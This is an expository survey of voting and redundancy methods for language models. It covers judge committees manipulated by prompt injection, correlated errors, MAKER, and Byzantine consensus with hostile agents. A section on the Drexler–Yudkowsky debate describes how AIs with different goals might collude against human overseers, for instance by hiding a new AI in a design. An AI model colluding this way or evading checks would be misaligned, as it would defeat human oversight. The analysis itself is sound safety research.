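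The noise is much larger than the attacker's change, so the noisy versions of the altered image look statistically much like those of the original. The answer is therefore guaranteed to stay the same for any change smaller than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Here σ is the strength of the noise, p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the most common answer and the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.5, a split of 90 to 10 gives R = 0.64, and a split of 60 to 40 gives 0.13. A change of size 1 could turn one black pixel white or alter 1,000 pixels by about 3 percent each. The user can only estimate the two probabilities by sampling, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong. Taking more samples reduces that chance.

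On ImageNet, a large photograph collection, Cohen and colleagues guaranteed correct answers on 49 percent of images against changes of size 0.5, with an ordinary accuracy of 67 percent. For changes of size 2, the guaranteed share fell to 19 percent and ordinary accuracy to 57 percent. Stronger noise protects against larger changes but also hides more of the picture.

Partition voting limits how many voters an attacker can reach, though those voters may then do anything. Randomized smoothing lets the attacker reach every voter but limits how much they can change the input. Neither limit holds for text planted in a document that all the voters read, because the text reaches every voter and the attacker can write whatever they like.

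### Judges that all read the same text

Developers often use language models as judges to grade other models' answers. Whoever writes an answer can include text meant to manipulate the judge, which is a form of prompt injection. Every judge on a committee reads the same answer, so one text can influence all of them.

In *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, Maloyan (2026) tested committees of five to seven different models that decided by majority vote. Attacks succeeded 73.8 percent of the time against the weakest judge, the small open model Gemma-3-4B, and 19.3 percent against a committee of seven.

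More votes alone cannot explain this improvement. Seven independent judges, each manipulated 73.8 percent of the time, would return a manipulated majority verdict in about 92 percent of cases. Maloyan attributes the gain to the variety of models on the committee. Some of them were presumably harder to manipulate than Gemma, because the open models tested were consistently more vulnerable than the proprietary ones. A single strong judge might therefore have achieved much of the improvement at a fraction of the cost.

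The judges' failures were not independent either. Manipulative text written for one open model also worked on another up to 62.6 percent of the time. The 19.3 percent was measured on particular attacks, and an attacker who could test each text on the whole committee might do better. Adding judges doesn't give a guarantee like that of partition voting, because nothing limits how many judges a single text can manipulate.

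## 2022–2026: majority votes among language models

Language models make mistakes even when nobody is attacking them, and they may answer a question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Answers can vary because models usually choose each token at random, favoring likelier ones. Developers make use of this variation by running a model several times on the same question and taking a vote among the answers.

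Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced the best-known version, self-consistency, in 2022. The model answers the same question several times, reasoning step by step each time, and the system returns the most common final answer regardless of the reasoning behind it. If ten runs on an arithmetic problem end with 18 five times, 26 three times and 14 twice, the system returns 18.

The random choices are independent from run to run, but the vote still tends to fail on any question where one wrong answer is more common than the right one.

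*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared self-consistency with single answers from a small open model. Voting raised the model's score from 74 to 81 percent on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and from 62 to 68 percent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. On harder problems from the AMC mathematics competition, voting raised the score only from 11.7 to 12.5 percent, presumably because the right answer was seldom the most common one.

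### A vote on every step

In a long task, one mistake in the middle can ruin everything after it, so a vote on the final answer comes too late. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that takes a vote at every step instead. MAKER solved a Towers of Hanoi puzzle of 1,048,575 moves without an error. This result is the strongest case so far for applying classical redundancy to language models.

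The puzzle has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks this takes 2^D − 1 moves, so 20 disks take just over a million. Models that write out the whole solution in one go are reliable up to five or six disks (at most 63 moves) and almost always fail beyond that. A model that gets each move right 99 percent of the time makes its first mistake after about 100 moves on average.

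In MAKER, each call to the model makes only one move. The prompt contains the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position. The strategy is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise, then make the only legal move with another disk, and repeat. The model returns its move and the resulting position, which the system passes to the next call. This means no call has to read the full history of moves, and reading a growing history tends to make models less reliable.

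Small steps also make voting practical. At 99 percent accuracy per move, a call that made 1,000 moves would get them all right about once in 23,000 attempts, so the system would need tens of thousands of attempts to produce two matching correct answers.

For each move, MAKER collects answers until one leads every other by k votes. Brun and colleagues had proposed the same rule, which they called iterative redundancy, for networks of unreliable computers. To find its error rate, suppose there are two candidate answers and each run independently returns the right one with probability p.

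Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead. If it contains j wrong votes, it contains j + k right ones, so its probability is p^(j+k)(1 − p)^j. Reversing every vote gives a sequence that ends with the wrong answer k ahead, and its probability is p^j(1 − p)^(j+k). Dividing one by the other gives (p/(1 − p))^k, whatever j is. The right answer is therefore (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely to win as the wrong one. Since one of them eventually wins, the probability of an error is

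1/(1 + (p/(1 − p))^k)

The table applies this to the 20-disk puzzle with p = 0.99.

| Required lead (k) | Average votes per step | Error per step | Expected errors in the whole puzzle | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 10,486 | practically zero |
| 2 | 2.04 | 0.0001 | 107 | practically zero |
| 3 | 3.06 | 0.000001 | 1.1 | 34% |
| 4 | 4.08 | 0.00000001 | 0.01 | 99% |

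Raising the required lead by one vote makes errors 99 times rarer and adds about one run per step. A task 99 times as long therefore needs a lead only one vote larger to have the same chance of a perfect solution. Ordinary code counts the matching answers, so the voter's error rate is negligible, unlike that of von Neumann's voting components.

### Discarding suspect answers

Before the vote, MAKER discards any answer that is longer than 750 tokens or has the wrong format, and prompts the model again. Meyerson and colleagues found that about one in a thousand short answers was wrong, compared with roughly one in ten answers longer than about 700 tokens. In one long answer, the model treated a disk as movable although another lay on top of it, found that the rules then made no sense, and repeated the same reasoning until it ran out of space.

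Long answers are so rare that discarding them hardly changes the average error rate. The main benefit is that fewer steps go wrong twice in a row. In preliminary tests on 10,000 random steps, no step failed in both of two runs, which suggested that errors were independent. But if one step in 10,000 reliably misled the model, a test of that size would have missed every such step more than a third of the time, and the full puzzle would have contained about a hundred of them.

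The full run showed some dependence between the votes' errors. If every step were equally difficult, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two steps. Before the software discarded any answers, both were wrong on many more, especially when it tried to repair badly formatted answers instead of rejecting them.

Most steps needed only three votes, but step 10,241 needed 18. On that step, the model often read one peg's list of disks in the wrong order and mistook the bottom disk for the top one. It then made an illegal move and wrote the resulting position in two ways. MAKER requires exact matches, so it counted the same mistake as two rival answers, and the right answer eventually won. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt between runs to make such repeated mistakes less likely, but they did not need this for the puzzle.

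They chose GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without extended reasoning, because it had the lowest expected total cost among the proprietary models they compared. The model o3-mini made fewer errors per step but would have cost more overall. With k = 3, the run took more than three million calls.

### Why Towers of Hanoi suited the method

Every move in the puzzle has one right answer, so votes can be counted just by comparing texts. The researchers supplied the strategy, and everything the model needs for a move fits in a short prompt. The steps are so alike that the error rate stayed almost constant as the number of disks grew. Because the correct moves are known, the researchers could measure the error rate on a sample and choose k before paying for the full run. Meyerson and colleagues state the general condition that, at every step, a correct answer must be likely and no wrong answer may be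 more likely.

An obvious objection to using the puzzle as a test is that a short computer program can solve it perfectly. Meyerson and colleagues reply that they wanted to find out whether language models could carry out very long tasks, not to solve the puzzle. They also consider the objection that real projects can survive a few errors, and reply that some safety-critical work cannot and that a zero-error standard exposes rare mistakes that a softer one would hide. Neither reply shows that the method works where nobody can supply the steps in advance.

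They began to address that problem using multiplication. One group of agents proposed ways to split each multiplication into simpler ones, other agents voted on the proposals, and the system repeated this until the pieces were small. With a high enough k, it solved every test problem that multiplied two five-digit numbers and 95 percent of those with six-digit numbers. Multiplication problems also have one right answer, though the work can be divided in more than one way.

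*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) places MAKER within a broader mathematical theory in which agents check small claims before others build on them. This checking makes errors shrink towards a low minimum instead of accumulating. The theory does not cover general debate between models, where messages can be persuasive and confidently wrong.

### How often different models make the same mistake

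A majority vote over repeated runs of one model cannot correct a mistake that the model makes every time. A vote among different models might, if they make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether they do, using models' published answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions on two leaderboards, Stanford's Helm and one run by HuggingFace. For each pair of models, the researchers counted how often both chose the same wrong option on the questions that both got wrong.

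| | Helm | HuggingFace |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Agreement when both models are wrong | 60% | 42% |
| Agreement if they picked wrong options at random | 33% | 13% |
| Change if both come from the same developer | +2 points | +7 points |
| Change if both have the same basic architecture | not measured | +8 points |
| Change if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average | +14 points | +5 points |

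The last three rows come from a statistical model that separates these influences. On Helm, accuracy mattered far more than the developer, so two strong models from different companies may share more mistakes than two weak models from the same company. Kim and colleagues also found that when Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 both erred, they gave the same wrong answer 99.9 percent of the time. The researchers knew of no published connection between the two models.

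Such agreement removes much of the protection that a vote gets from having many possible answers. Two random picks from r equally likely options match with probability 1/r, so 42 percent agreement is the rate expected with about 2.4 wrong options. Most of the HuggingFace questions have nine wrong options, so these models show the effect that McAllister and colleagues warned about. Some of the agreement may come from plausible wrong options and some from similar training, but the effect on a vote is the same.

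### Fifteen models on Colombian law

The leaderboard data cover older models, but the same problem appears among newer ones. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 305 four-option legal questions. The models had no internet access.

| | Share of questions right |
|---|---|
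| Average of the 15 models | 74.6% |
| Majority vote of all 15 | 84.3% |
| Best single model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 90.5% |
| At least one model right | 98.4% |

The vote was more accurate than 11 of the 15 models but less accurate than the other four. If the models had erred independently at their measured rates, a majority would have been right on more than 98 percent of the questions. Models that got the same question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average.

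Some of the hardest questions show why the models made the same errors. Two required a government resolution that the prompt did not include, and another depended on a court ruling that was probably too recent for the models' training data. The models also tended to pick a plausible specific option when the correct answer was one such as "none of the above". Adding more models with the same gaps would not have corrected these errors.

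Manrique and colleagues' evidence does not support their conclusion that the models collectively know the answers but that no voting rule can extract them without outside help. Fifteen models guessing at random among four options would include at least one right answer 98.7 percent of the time, so a figure of 98.4 percent is weak evidence of collective knowledge. The researchers also tested only an equal vote, in which Command R, right on 58 percent of the questions, counted as much as Gemini. Giving better models more weight might have worked better.

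### The effective number of votes

Statisticians have a simple formula for how much information correlated votes contain. Let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two voters, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. If each error has variance v, the share of wrong votes among N voters has variance

(v/N)(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

With independent voters, the variance would be v divided by their number. The N correlated votes are therefore as informative, by this measure, as

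N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Fifteen voters with a correlation of 0.5 count as 15/8, or about 1.9.

| Correlation (ρ) | 3 voters | 15 voters | 100 voters | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 15 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

The effective number of voters never exceeds 1/ρ, however many take part. It describes the spread of the votes, not the error rate. A correlation of 0.1 only reduces three votes to an effective 2.5, but a similar correlation removed most of the benefit of voting in the common-cause model.

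Bugaud (2026), in *Hidden Clones*, measured these correlations for 17 models that answer questions about images, drawn from eight families such as Qwen2.5 and InternVL. The average correlation in accuracy was 0.67 within a family and 0.53 between families. By the formula, the 17 models were therefore equivalent to only about 1.7 independent voters. Bugaud used a different method, based on the number of separate patterns in the errors, and got 2.9. On the VQAv2 test, a vote weighted by accuracy scored 86.7 percent, compared with 86.3 for the best single model.

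Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, proved that correlation can set a floor below which no number of models reduces the error. In their model, every question has a hidden difficulty that all the models share, and each model adds its own independent luck. A model errs when the combination crosses a threshold. With very many models, luck averages out, and the vote fails on exactly those questions that are difficult enough to defeat more than half of the models. For models with error rate ε, such questions occur with probability

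Φ(Φ⁻¹(ε)/√ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. The correlation ρ here is between the models' hidden scores and is usually higher than the correlation between their actual errors. On a set of medical questions, Turkmen and colleagues estimated it at 0.55 on average. With that correlation and an error rate of 20 percent, even an unlimited number of models would still be wrong 12.8 percent of the time. Three independent models with the same individual error rate would be wrong only 10.4 percent of the time.

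### Choosing models for their differences

Turkmen and colleagues prove that if errors were independent, the best committee would consist of the most accurate models. When errors are correlated, a somewhat weaker model may add more because it fails on different questions. They therefore built committees one model at a time, each time adding the model whose answers provided the most information about the truth beyond what the existing members' answers provided.

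They tested this on yes/no versions of the medical questions with 12 models. A committee of the five most accurate models had an error rate of 17.0 percent, compared with 16.3 percent for their own selection of five. In one run, that selection consisted of two OpenAI models, Qwen3, Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The best single model in that run, GPT-5-chat, was wrong 16.9 percent of the time, so the four additional models lowered the error rate by roughly half a percentage point.

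Favouring diversity too strongly when choosing models made the results worse. A rule that penalised any overlap in answers selected models that were right only about two thirds of the time, and its error rate levelled off around 17.3 percent. In a similar test on MMLU, a committee of all 13 available models was wrong 17.1 percent of the time, compared with about 15 percent for the best model alone. Part of the extra error comes from the way Turkmen and colleagues combined the answers. Their method uses labelled examples to estimate what each pattern of votes implies, and 13 models can produce 8,192 patterns.

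Kim and colleagues found the same tension between accuracy and diversity in a simulated job market, where companies used language models to rank applicants. The best applicants were most likely to find jobs when each company used a recent model from one of the leading developers, even though those models' mistakes were more alike than those of randomly selected models.

### Giving each family one vote

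Five of Bugaud's 17 models belonged to the Qwen2.5 family and could together outvote several smaller families. One remedy is to vote within each family first, then among the families. This nested vote is worse than a single vote when voters are independent and equally good, but here it keeps a mistake shared by all five Qwen2.5 models from being counted five times.

On 2.5 percent of the VQAv2 questions, the best model was right and the ordinary weighted vote was wrong. Family voting raised the score on those questions from 0 to 26 percent. But it lost 1.5 percentage points on the easier questions that make up almost half of the test, because a weak family had more influence. By the published figures, this loss slightly exceeded the gain.

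Bugaud then tried three refinements. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, relative to an ordinary vote weighted by each model's accuracy.

| Method | VQAv2 | TextVQA | GQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote by family, with extra weight for the best families | +0.49 | −0.60 | +0.25 |
| Single vote, with less weight for members of large families and more for good families | +0.17 | +0.21 | +0.31 |
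| Trained classifier that scores each candidate answer | +0.68 | +0.61 | +2.45 |

Family voting lost accuracy on TextVQA, which requires reading text in images, because the large Qwen2.5 family was especially good at that. Reducing its influence removed useful votes along with repeated mistakes. The classifier avoided this loss by learning from labelled questions how much to trust an answer based on how many models and families supported it and how accurate they were. On GQA, it scored 66.5 percent, compared with 64.3 for the best single model and 64.0 for the ordinary vote. But it needs labelled questions, which users often lack for new kinds of task.

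### Checking the reasoning where answers diverge

A majority vote counts answers without weighing the reasoning behind them, so three agents that make the same mistake outvote one that reasons correctly. Yang and colleagues built AgentAuditor to compare the agents' reasoning. It breaks each agent's reasoning into steps and merges matching steps into a tree, which branches wherever the agents disagree. At each branching point, another language model, the auditor, reads the shared reasoning so far and the next few steps of each branch, then picks the better-supported branch.

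In one example, several agents calculated how much pizza a group needed. One line of reasoning mixed up quantities for pizzas of different sizes, and another counted someone called Kate, who was not in the problem. The auditor rejected both and chose the correct minority answer. The procedure resembles the search for the first disputed step in refereed delegation, but a language model can misjudge that step, while the referee could carry it out exactly.

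Auditors can also side with the majority simply because it is the majority. Yang and colleagues therefore trained theirs on pairs of right and wrong branches with varying levels of support, so that the number of supporters did not reliably show which branch was right. Auditing was about 3.2 percentage points more accurate than majority voting on average across four multi-agent systems and four sets of questions.

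| | GSM8K | AMC |
|---|---|---|
| Right after auditing, when the majority was right | 97% | 92% |
| Right after auditing, when only a minority was right | 65% | 82% |

On GSM8K, the auditor therefore overturned about 3 percent of correct majorities and chose the minority's answer in 65 percent of the cases where it was correct. At those rates, auditing raises accuracy if cases with a correct minority are at least 4 percent as common as cases with a correct majority. Better models produce fewer cases with a correct minority. Auditing added 3.3 to 4.1 points on GSM8K with a three-billion-parameter Llama model, but only 0.4 to 0.7 points with a stronger Qwen model that was already right about 93 percent of the time.

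Auditing took 973 tokens per question, about 45 percent fewer than having a model read all the arguments in full. These tokens are in addition to those used to run the agents. Auditing helps only if at least one agent has reasoned correctly, because when they all make the same mistake, the tree contains no correct branch for the auditor to choose.

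## 2022–2026: hostile and colluding agents among the voters

Models with the same blind spot agree on a wrong answer by accident, but hostile agents can do so deliberately. People have long disputed whether AI systems with different goals would cooperate in this way. The experiments are more recent and more modest in scope. They test how well a group of language models copes when researchers instruct some of its members to disrupt it.

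### The dispute over collusion

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his writing on nanotechnology, thinks developers can prevent collusion even among systems far more capable than people. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argues for systems that only answer questions, with some proposing plans and others looking for faults in them. He adapts the argument in a later post, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, and adds that around 1990 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky urged him to publish the idea.

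Drexler says collusion is easy when the scheme needs few participants and survives a few defections, and when the participants have similar histories and goals, communicate freely, and interact repeatedly while observing each other's actions. Developers can reverse each condition by using many different systems with narrow roles, limiting the channels between them, and giving each system a single question with no memory of earlier ones. He adds that developers already have practical reasons to build this way, since varied proposals and independent critics also improve the answers.

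The number of defectors a scheme can survive matters most for voting. Suppose 21 systems examine a plan, and each would join a conspiracy with probability 0.9, independently of the others. In a majority vote, the conspirators almost certainly win. If one sound objection is enough to stop the plan, the conspiracy needs all 21 systems, and the probability that all of them join is only 11 percent. By Drexler's criteria, a majority vote is therefore a poor defence, because partial collusion is enough to defeat it. But if any critic can stop a plan, one hostile critic can block every good plan unless someone can tell sound objections from false ones. And if a single consideration sways all 21 systems together, the conspiracy succeeds 90 percent of the time even when one sound objection would stop it.

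Eliezer Yudkowsky, who also criticised Christiano's scheme, expects these arrangements to fail once the systems are capable enough. Two programs that can accurately predict each other's reasoning could each establish, without communicating, that the other will cooperate. People could not join the deal, because they cannot reason reliably about such programs. In his example, one AI designs a complicated machine and another, with different goals, checks the design. The designer could commit to sharing the gains with any checker that approves it. It could also hide a new AI in the design, noticeable to the checker but not to people, that would divide the gains between them. *A Common Sense Case for Mutually Misaligned AGIs Allying* treats such mutual prediction as plausible but argues that AIs could form an alliance without it.

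AIs with different goals can still have an incentive to cooperate. Suppose two AIs can either seize a resource together and toss a coin for it, or refuse and get nothing. If each values winning at 1 and everything else at 0, cooperating is worth 0.5 to each and refusing is worth 0. The incentive disappears only if each AI considers the other's success exactly as bad as its own is good, which makes the coin toss worth 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. When others suggested training some systems to oppose the rest, Yudkowsky answered that giving AIs exactly opposite goals would require far more control over what they value than current training provides.

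| | Drexler | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity | Different training, knowledge and roles make a common scheme hard to sustain | Different systems can still gain by cooperating |
| Communication | Developers can restrict it to a few narrow channels | Predicting each other's reasoning can replace messages |
| Shared aims | Developers can give systems opposing tasks | Only exactly opposite goals remove the incentive |
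| Relative ability | Critics as capable as the proposers can expose deception | People are the weakest party, so any deal leaves them out |

In an online exchange, Drexler told Yudkowsky that dismissing a promising approach requires something like a theorem. Yudkowsky did not expect a formal proof, and granted that relatively weak AI systems might fail to cooperate, but he asked how those systems could protect anyone from stronger ones built six months later. Drexler answered that they could help people plan, test and build defences first. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether systems too weak to collude would be strong enough to be useful. Christiano's requirement that the agents have balanced abilities doesn't settle that question, because agents equally capable of detecting harm may also be equally capable of making a deal.

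Another participant in the debate found Drexler convincing about large, carefully designed groups of AIs, but agreed with Yudkowsky about two unconstrained AIs, such as a pair arguing before a judge. He expected collusion between two such AIs to become almost certain as they grew more capable.

### Agreeing on a number

In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) tested whether groups of Qwen3 models could agree on a number. This should be easy, because the agents do not care which number they choose. Each agent starts with a random whole number from 0 to 50. In every round it proposes a number, explains its choice to the others, and votes to stop or continue. The game ends when two thirds of all agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. The group succeeds if every honest agent then holds the same number and at least one of them started with it.

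They first ran 600 games without any hostile agents.

| Games without hostile agents | Ended in valid agreement |
|---|---|
| All games | 41.6% |
| Smaller model (Qwen3-8B) | 15.8% |
| Larger model (Qwen3-14B) | 67.4% |
| Larger model, warned that hostile agents may be present | 59.1% |
| Larger model, no warning | 75.4% |
| Groups of four, both models | 46.6% |
| Groups of 16, both models | 33.3% |

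A few lines of ordinary code would have produced agreement every time by having each agent adopt the lowest number proposed in the first round. The models had to settle on a rule like this by talking. Merely warning them about hostile agents made agreement less likely when none were present.

Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four hostile agents to a group of eight honest ones, and ran 25 games for each number of hostile agents. A single hostile agent made the success rate collapse, although classical protocols with 3m + 1 copies would have tolerated three. The task was also easier than the generals' problem, since a hostile agent had to send everyone the same message and could not forge or block anyone else's. Nearly all the failed games ran out of time, and the honest agents seldom stopped while they still held different numbers.

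Some of the stalling probably comes from the rules of the game. If four hostile agents always vote to continue, all eight honest agents have to vote to stop in the same round to end the game. One line of the honest agents' instructions also required *all* agents to propose the same number to win, which a hostile agent can always prevent, while another line required this only of the honest agents. A model that took the first line literally would have kept playing.

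A stall is easier to deal with than a false answer, because the operator knows something has gone wrong and can fall back on a person or another system. But one agent may be enough for an attacker who only wants to stop the work. The experiment cannot measure how often hostile agents would get a group to accept a false answer, because no number in this game is more correct than another.

### Discarding the highest and lowest values

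Computer scientists found a remedy for numbers sent by hostile agents in the 1980s. If there are at most B hostile agents, each honest agent ignores the B highest and the B lowest values it receives. Suppose five honest agents propose 21, 23, 24, 25 and 27, and two hostile ones propose 1 and 49. Discarding two values from each end leaves 23, 24 and 25.

The rule also works if the hostile agents choose less obvious numbers. If a hostile value survives, B discarded values lie above it. At most B − 1 of those can come from the other hostile agents, so at least one is honest. The same holds for the values below it. Any surviving value therefore lies between two honest ones.

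In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) applied this filter to a similar game with 15 honest agents, all running a three-billion-parameter Llama model. They told the hostile agents to pull the group apart, some towards 50 and others towards 0. The table gives the share of games in which all the honest agents ended with the same number. Temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is.

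| Temperature | No hostile agents | Two hostile, no filter | Two hostile, filter | Four hostile, no filter | Four hostile, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 80% | 80% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 10% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 90% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 90% |

With 15 honest agents, classical theory guarantees that some method tolerates up to seven hostile ones. The models failed with two hostile agents, and giving them 20 or 30 rounds instead of ten did not reliably help. The guarantee applies only if the agents follow such a method, and models told to move towards the bulk of the proposals might not.

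Each percentage in the table comes from only ten games. Ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate as low as 74 percent, so the results show a large improvement, but ten games are too few to show whether voting achieves the very low error rates it is meant to.

Some of the improvement came from showing the agents fewer values, rather than from removing hostile ones. Anand and Pappas also tested a filter that always discarded six values from each end, regardless of how many agents were hostile. With no hostile agents, it raised the share of successful games from 60 to 100 percent. It removed about twelve of the fifteen honest values, and the agents agreed more easily when they saw only the few in the middle. A designer who does not know the number of hostile agents can therefore use a high estimate. In a network where each agent heard from only some of the others, the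 agents already agreed without the filter in most games with up to four hostile members, and the filter added little.

The hostile agents did not know about the filter, and their instructions made them propose values that it removes. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that a more sophisticated adversary could stay within the range of honest values. It might then keep the group from settling, or pull it towards the worst honest value. A value within that range can still be harmful if the honest values vary a lot. For example, if honest agents' estimates of a safe dose range from 10 to 40 milligrams, and more than 15 is dangerous, a hostile agent that argues for 35 passes the filter.

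### Scoring the answers of other agents

Most questions do not have answers that an agent can sort from low to high. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, replace sorting with judgment. They distinguish faulty agents, which follow the procedure but make mistakes, from adversarial ones, which may do anything. Both count towards a limit F, the largest number of unreliable agents that any reliable agent may be connected to. Each round of their method, Self-Anchored Consensus, has four steps:

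- Every agent sends its current answer to the agents it is connected to.
- It scores each answer it receives from 0 to 1, using its own model, and scores its own answer in the same way.
- It discards up to F of the lowest-scoring answers, but only those that score below its own.
- It reads the remaining answers with their scores, and then either revises its answer or keeps it.

The network also needs enough links to stay connected when every agent ignores F others. Lee and colleagues require that for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group has a member connected to F + 1 or more agents outside that group.

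An earlier method had agents report their own confidence and gave more weight to the most confident, so a hostile agent can defeat it by always claiming to be certain. Lee and colleagues compared the two methods on mathematics problems with seven agents and F = 3. In the first three rows of the table, the group has four strong agents, two weaker honest ones and one hostile one. In the last row, it has four strong agents and three hostile ones. The last two columns show how often a majority of the honest agents were right after six rounds.

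| Problems and strong model | One strong agent before any discussion | Self-reported confidence | Self-Anchored Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 100 problems (GPT-4o-mini) | 77–81% | 38–49% | 78–79% |
| MATH-500 (Qwen3-4B) | 68–69% | 47–50% | 73–75% |
| AIME 2025 (Qwen3-4B-Thinking) | 74–78% | 0% | 77–83% |
| HMMT-25 (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 100% | 10% | 93% |

Scoring by the receiver prevents the collapse, but on the first set of problems the group does only about as well as one strong agent working alone. Seven agents need 91 model calls for six rounds, compared with seven for a simple vote.

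The last row shows that discussion can do harm even with this defence. All four GPT-5.6 Sol agents solved every problem before reading any other agent's answer, and the three hostile agents were always wrong. A plain vote on the first answers would have been right every time, by four votes to three. After six rounds of discussion, the honest majority was wrong on about one problem in 15. The agents had no need to discuss these problems, because the answers are short and definite enough for a voter to compare directly.

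The 3m + 1 rule requires ten copies to tolerate three unreliable agents, but Lee and colleagues use seven. Their method needs fewer because it relies on the agents to recognise good answers. They prove that every answer a reliable agent keeps scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable agent. This guarantees only a minimum score, so a false answer that looks convincing to the model scores well and stays in. An overconfident agent may also give correct answers low scores and discard them, which Lee and colleagues name as a main weakness.

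The hostile agents in these tests repeated wrong answers that a weaker model had prepared in advance, and claimed full confidence in them without trying to make them convincing. The tests are therefore much harder on the older method, which relies on agents' stated confidence, than on a method that ignores it. An adversary that wrote its answers to get high scores from the scoring model might do much better.

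### Agreement in meaning

Language models that agree still word their answers differently, so the system tallying their votes cannot simply count identical outputs, as Byzantine protocols do. It can compare short verdicts such as "supported" or "insufficient evidence" and ignore the reasoning, but then a group can approve a verdict that its members reached for incompatible reasons.

*Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (Xu, Ounis and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol that also checks whether the agents' reasoning agrees. A language-processing model represents each text as a direction in a many-dimensional space, so that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. The protocol approves a result if enough agents give the same verdict and their texts lie within 0.65 radians (about 37 degrees) of a central one.

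The check fails because honest agents differ so much from each other. In one test, Xu and colleagues wrote hostile texts that gave the same verdict as most honest agents and corrupted only the reasoning.

| Texts | Distance from the centre of the honest texts |
|---|---|
| Honest, median | 30° |
| Honest, 90th percentile | 57° |
| Hostile, medians of the different types | 33–49° |
| Limit for approval | 37° |

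Any limit wide enough to admit nearly all the honest texts also admits most of the hostile ones. Of the attacks designed to avoid detection, 90 percent fell within 37 degrees. In a larger test, the filter was set to reject 5 percent of honest texts and caught at most 8 percent of hostile ones. Discarding extreme numbers has the same weakness, because an attacker can always hide among honest agents that disagree widely.

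A simpler rule, which compares the words the agents used without any trained model, worked better, catching 38 to 80 percent of the attacks at the same false-alarm rate. Requiring a stricter answer format made the honest texts about twenty times more alike and left the hostile ones as far from them as before. A developer may therefore gain more by restricting how agents answer than by improving the filter, although a strict format leaves less room for answers that nobody anticipated.

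Xu and colleagues also found that two hostile agents could reverse a decision under their own protocol, which was supposed to tolerate two. On one claim, eight honest agents split five to three in favour of "insufficient". Two hostile agents voted "support", which tied the vote at five each, and the published tie-breaking rule favoured "support". The five "support" texts were similar enough to pass the check on meaning, so the protocol certified the honest minority's verdict. The theorems Xu and colleagues had proved about the protocol were all true, but none covered the tie.

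They fixed this with four lines of code that require the winning verdict to lead by at least one vote. The fix removed the errors in their tests, but a lead of one is smaller than the number of hostile votes. If four honest agents vote for "insufficient", three for "support" and one for a third verdict, two hostile agents can make "support" win five to four. The lead has to be larger than f to be certain that f hostile agents did not decide the result.

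Xu and colleagues prove that checking the meaning cannot add approvals once a result is that secure. Whenever the check guarantees a valid verdict, the lead is already larger than f, so a certified majority vote would also have accepted the verdict. In their tests, the two rules approved exactly the same tasks. The check on meaning does give auditors a better record, which they can use later to test whether a statement fits the approved reasoning, but it did not make the decisions safer.

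### When good agents do not stay good

Byzantine protocols assume that good copies keep working correctly whatever messages they receive. But language models can change their answers after reading other agents' messages, so the number of agents giving wrong answers can grow during the discussion. In Lee and colleagues' tests on AIME 2025, six rounds of Self-Anchored Consensus lowered the strong agents' individual accuracy from 74–78 percent to 67–70 percent.

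A group can even go wrong without a hostile member. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, measured how eight models change their minds, over 73,080 controlled exchanges. A model states how likely it considers a claim, reads another agent's estimate, and gives a new one. If the first estimate is x, the other agent's is y and the new one is x′, the weight that the model gives to the other agent is

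(x′ − x)/(y − x)

Dhayalkar found that models can give another agent's estimate a weight outside the range from 0 to 1. The weight is the change in the model's estimate divided by the initial gap between the other agent's estimate and its own. If a model at 0.4 reads an estimate of 0.6 and moves to 0.5, the weight is 0.5, which is ordinary averaging. If it moves to 0.7, the weight is 1.5 and the new estimate is more extreme than either of the old ones. If it moves to 0.3, away from the other agent, the weight is −0.5. Classical theories of agreement allow only weights from 0 to 1, because the spread of opinions in a group then cannot grow. Dhayalkar also found that the wording of a message changed its effect.

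This weakens the guarantee from discarding extreme values. The filter keeps everything an agent reads within the honest range, but the agent may still respond with a value outside it.

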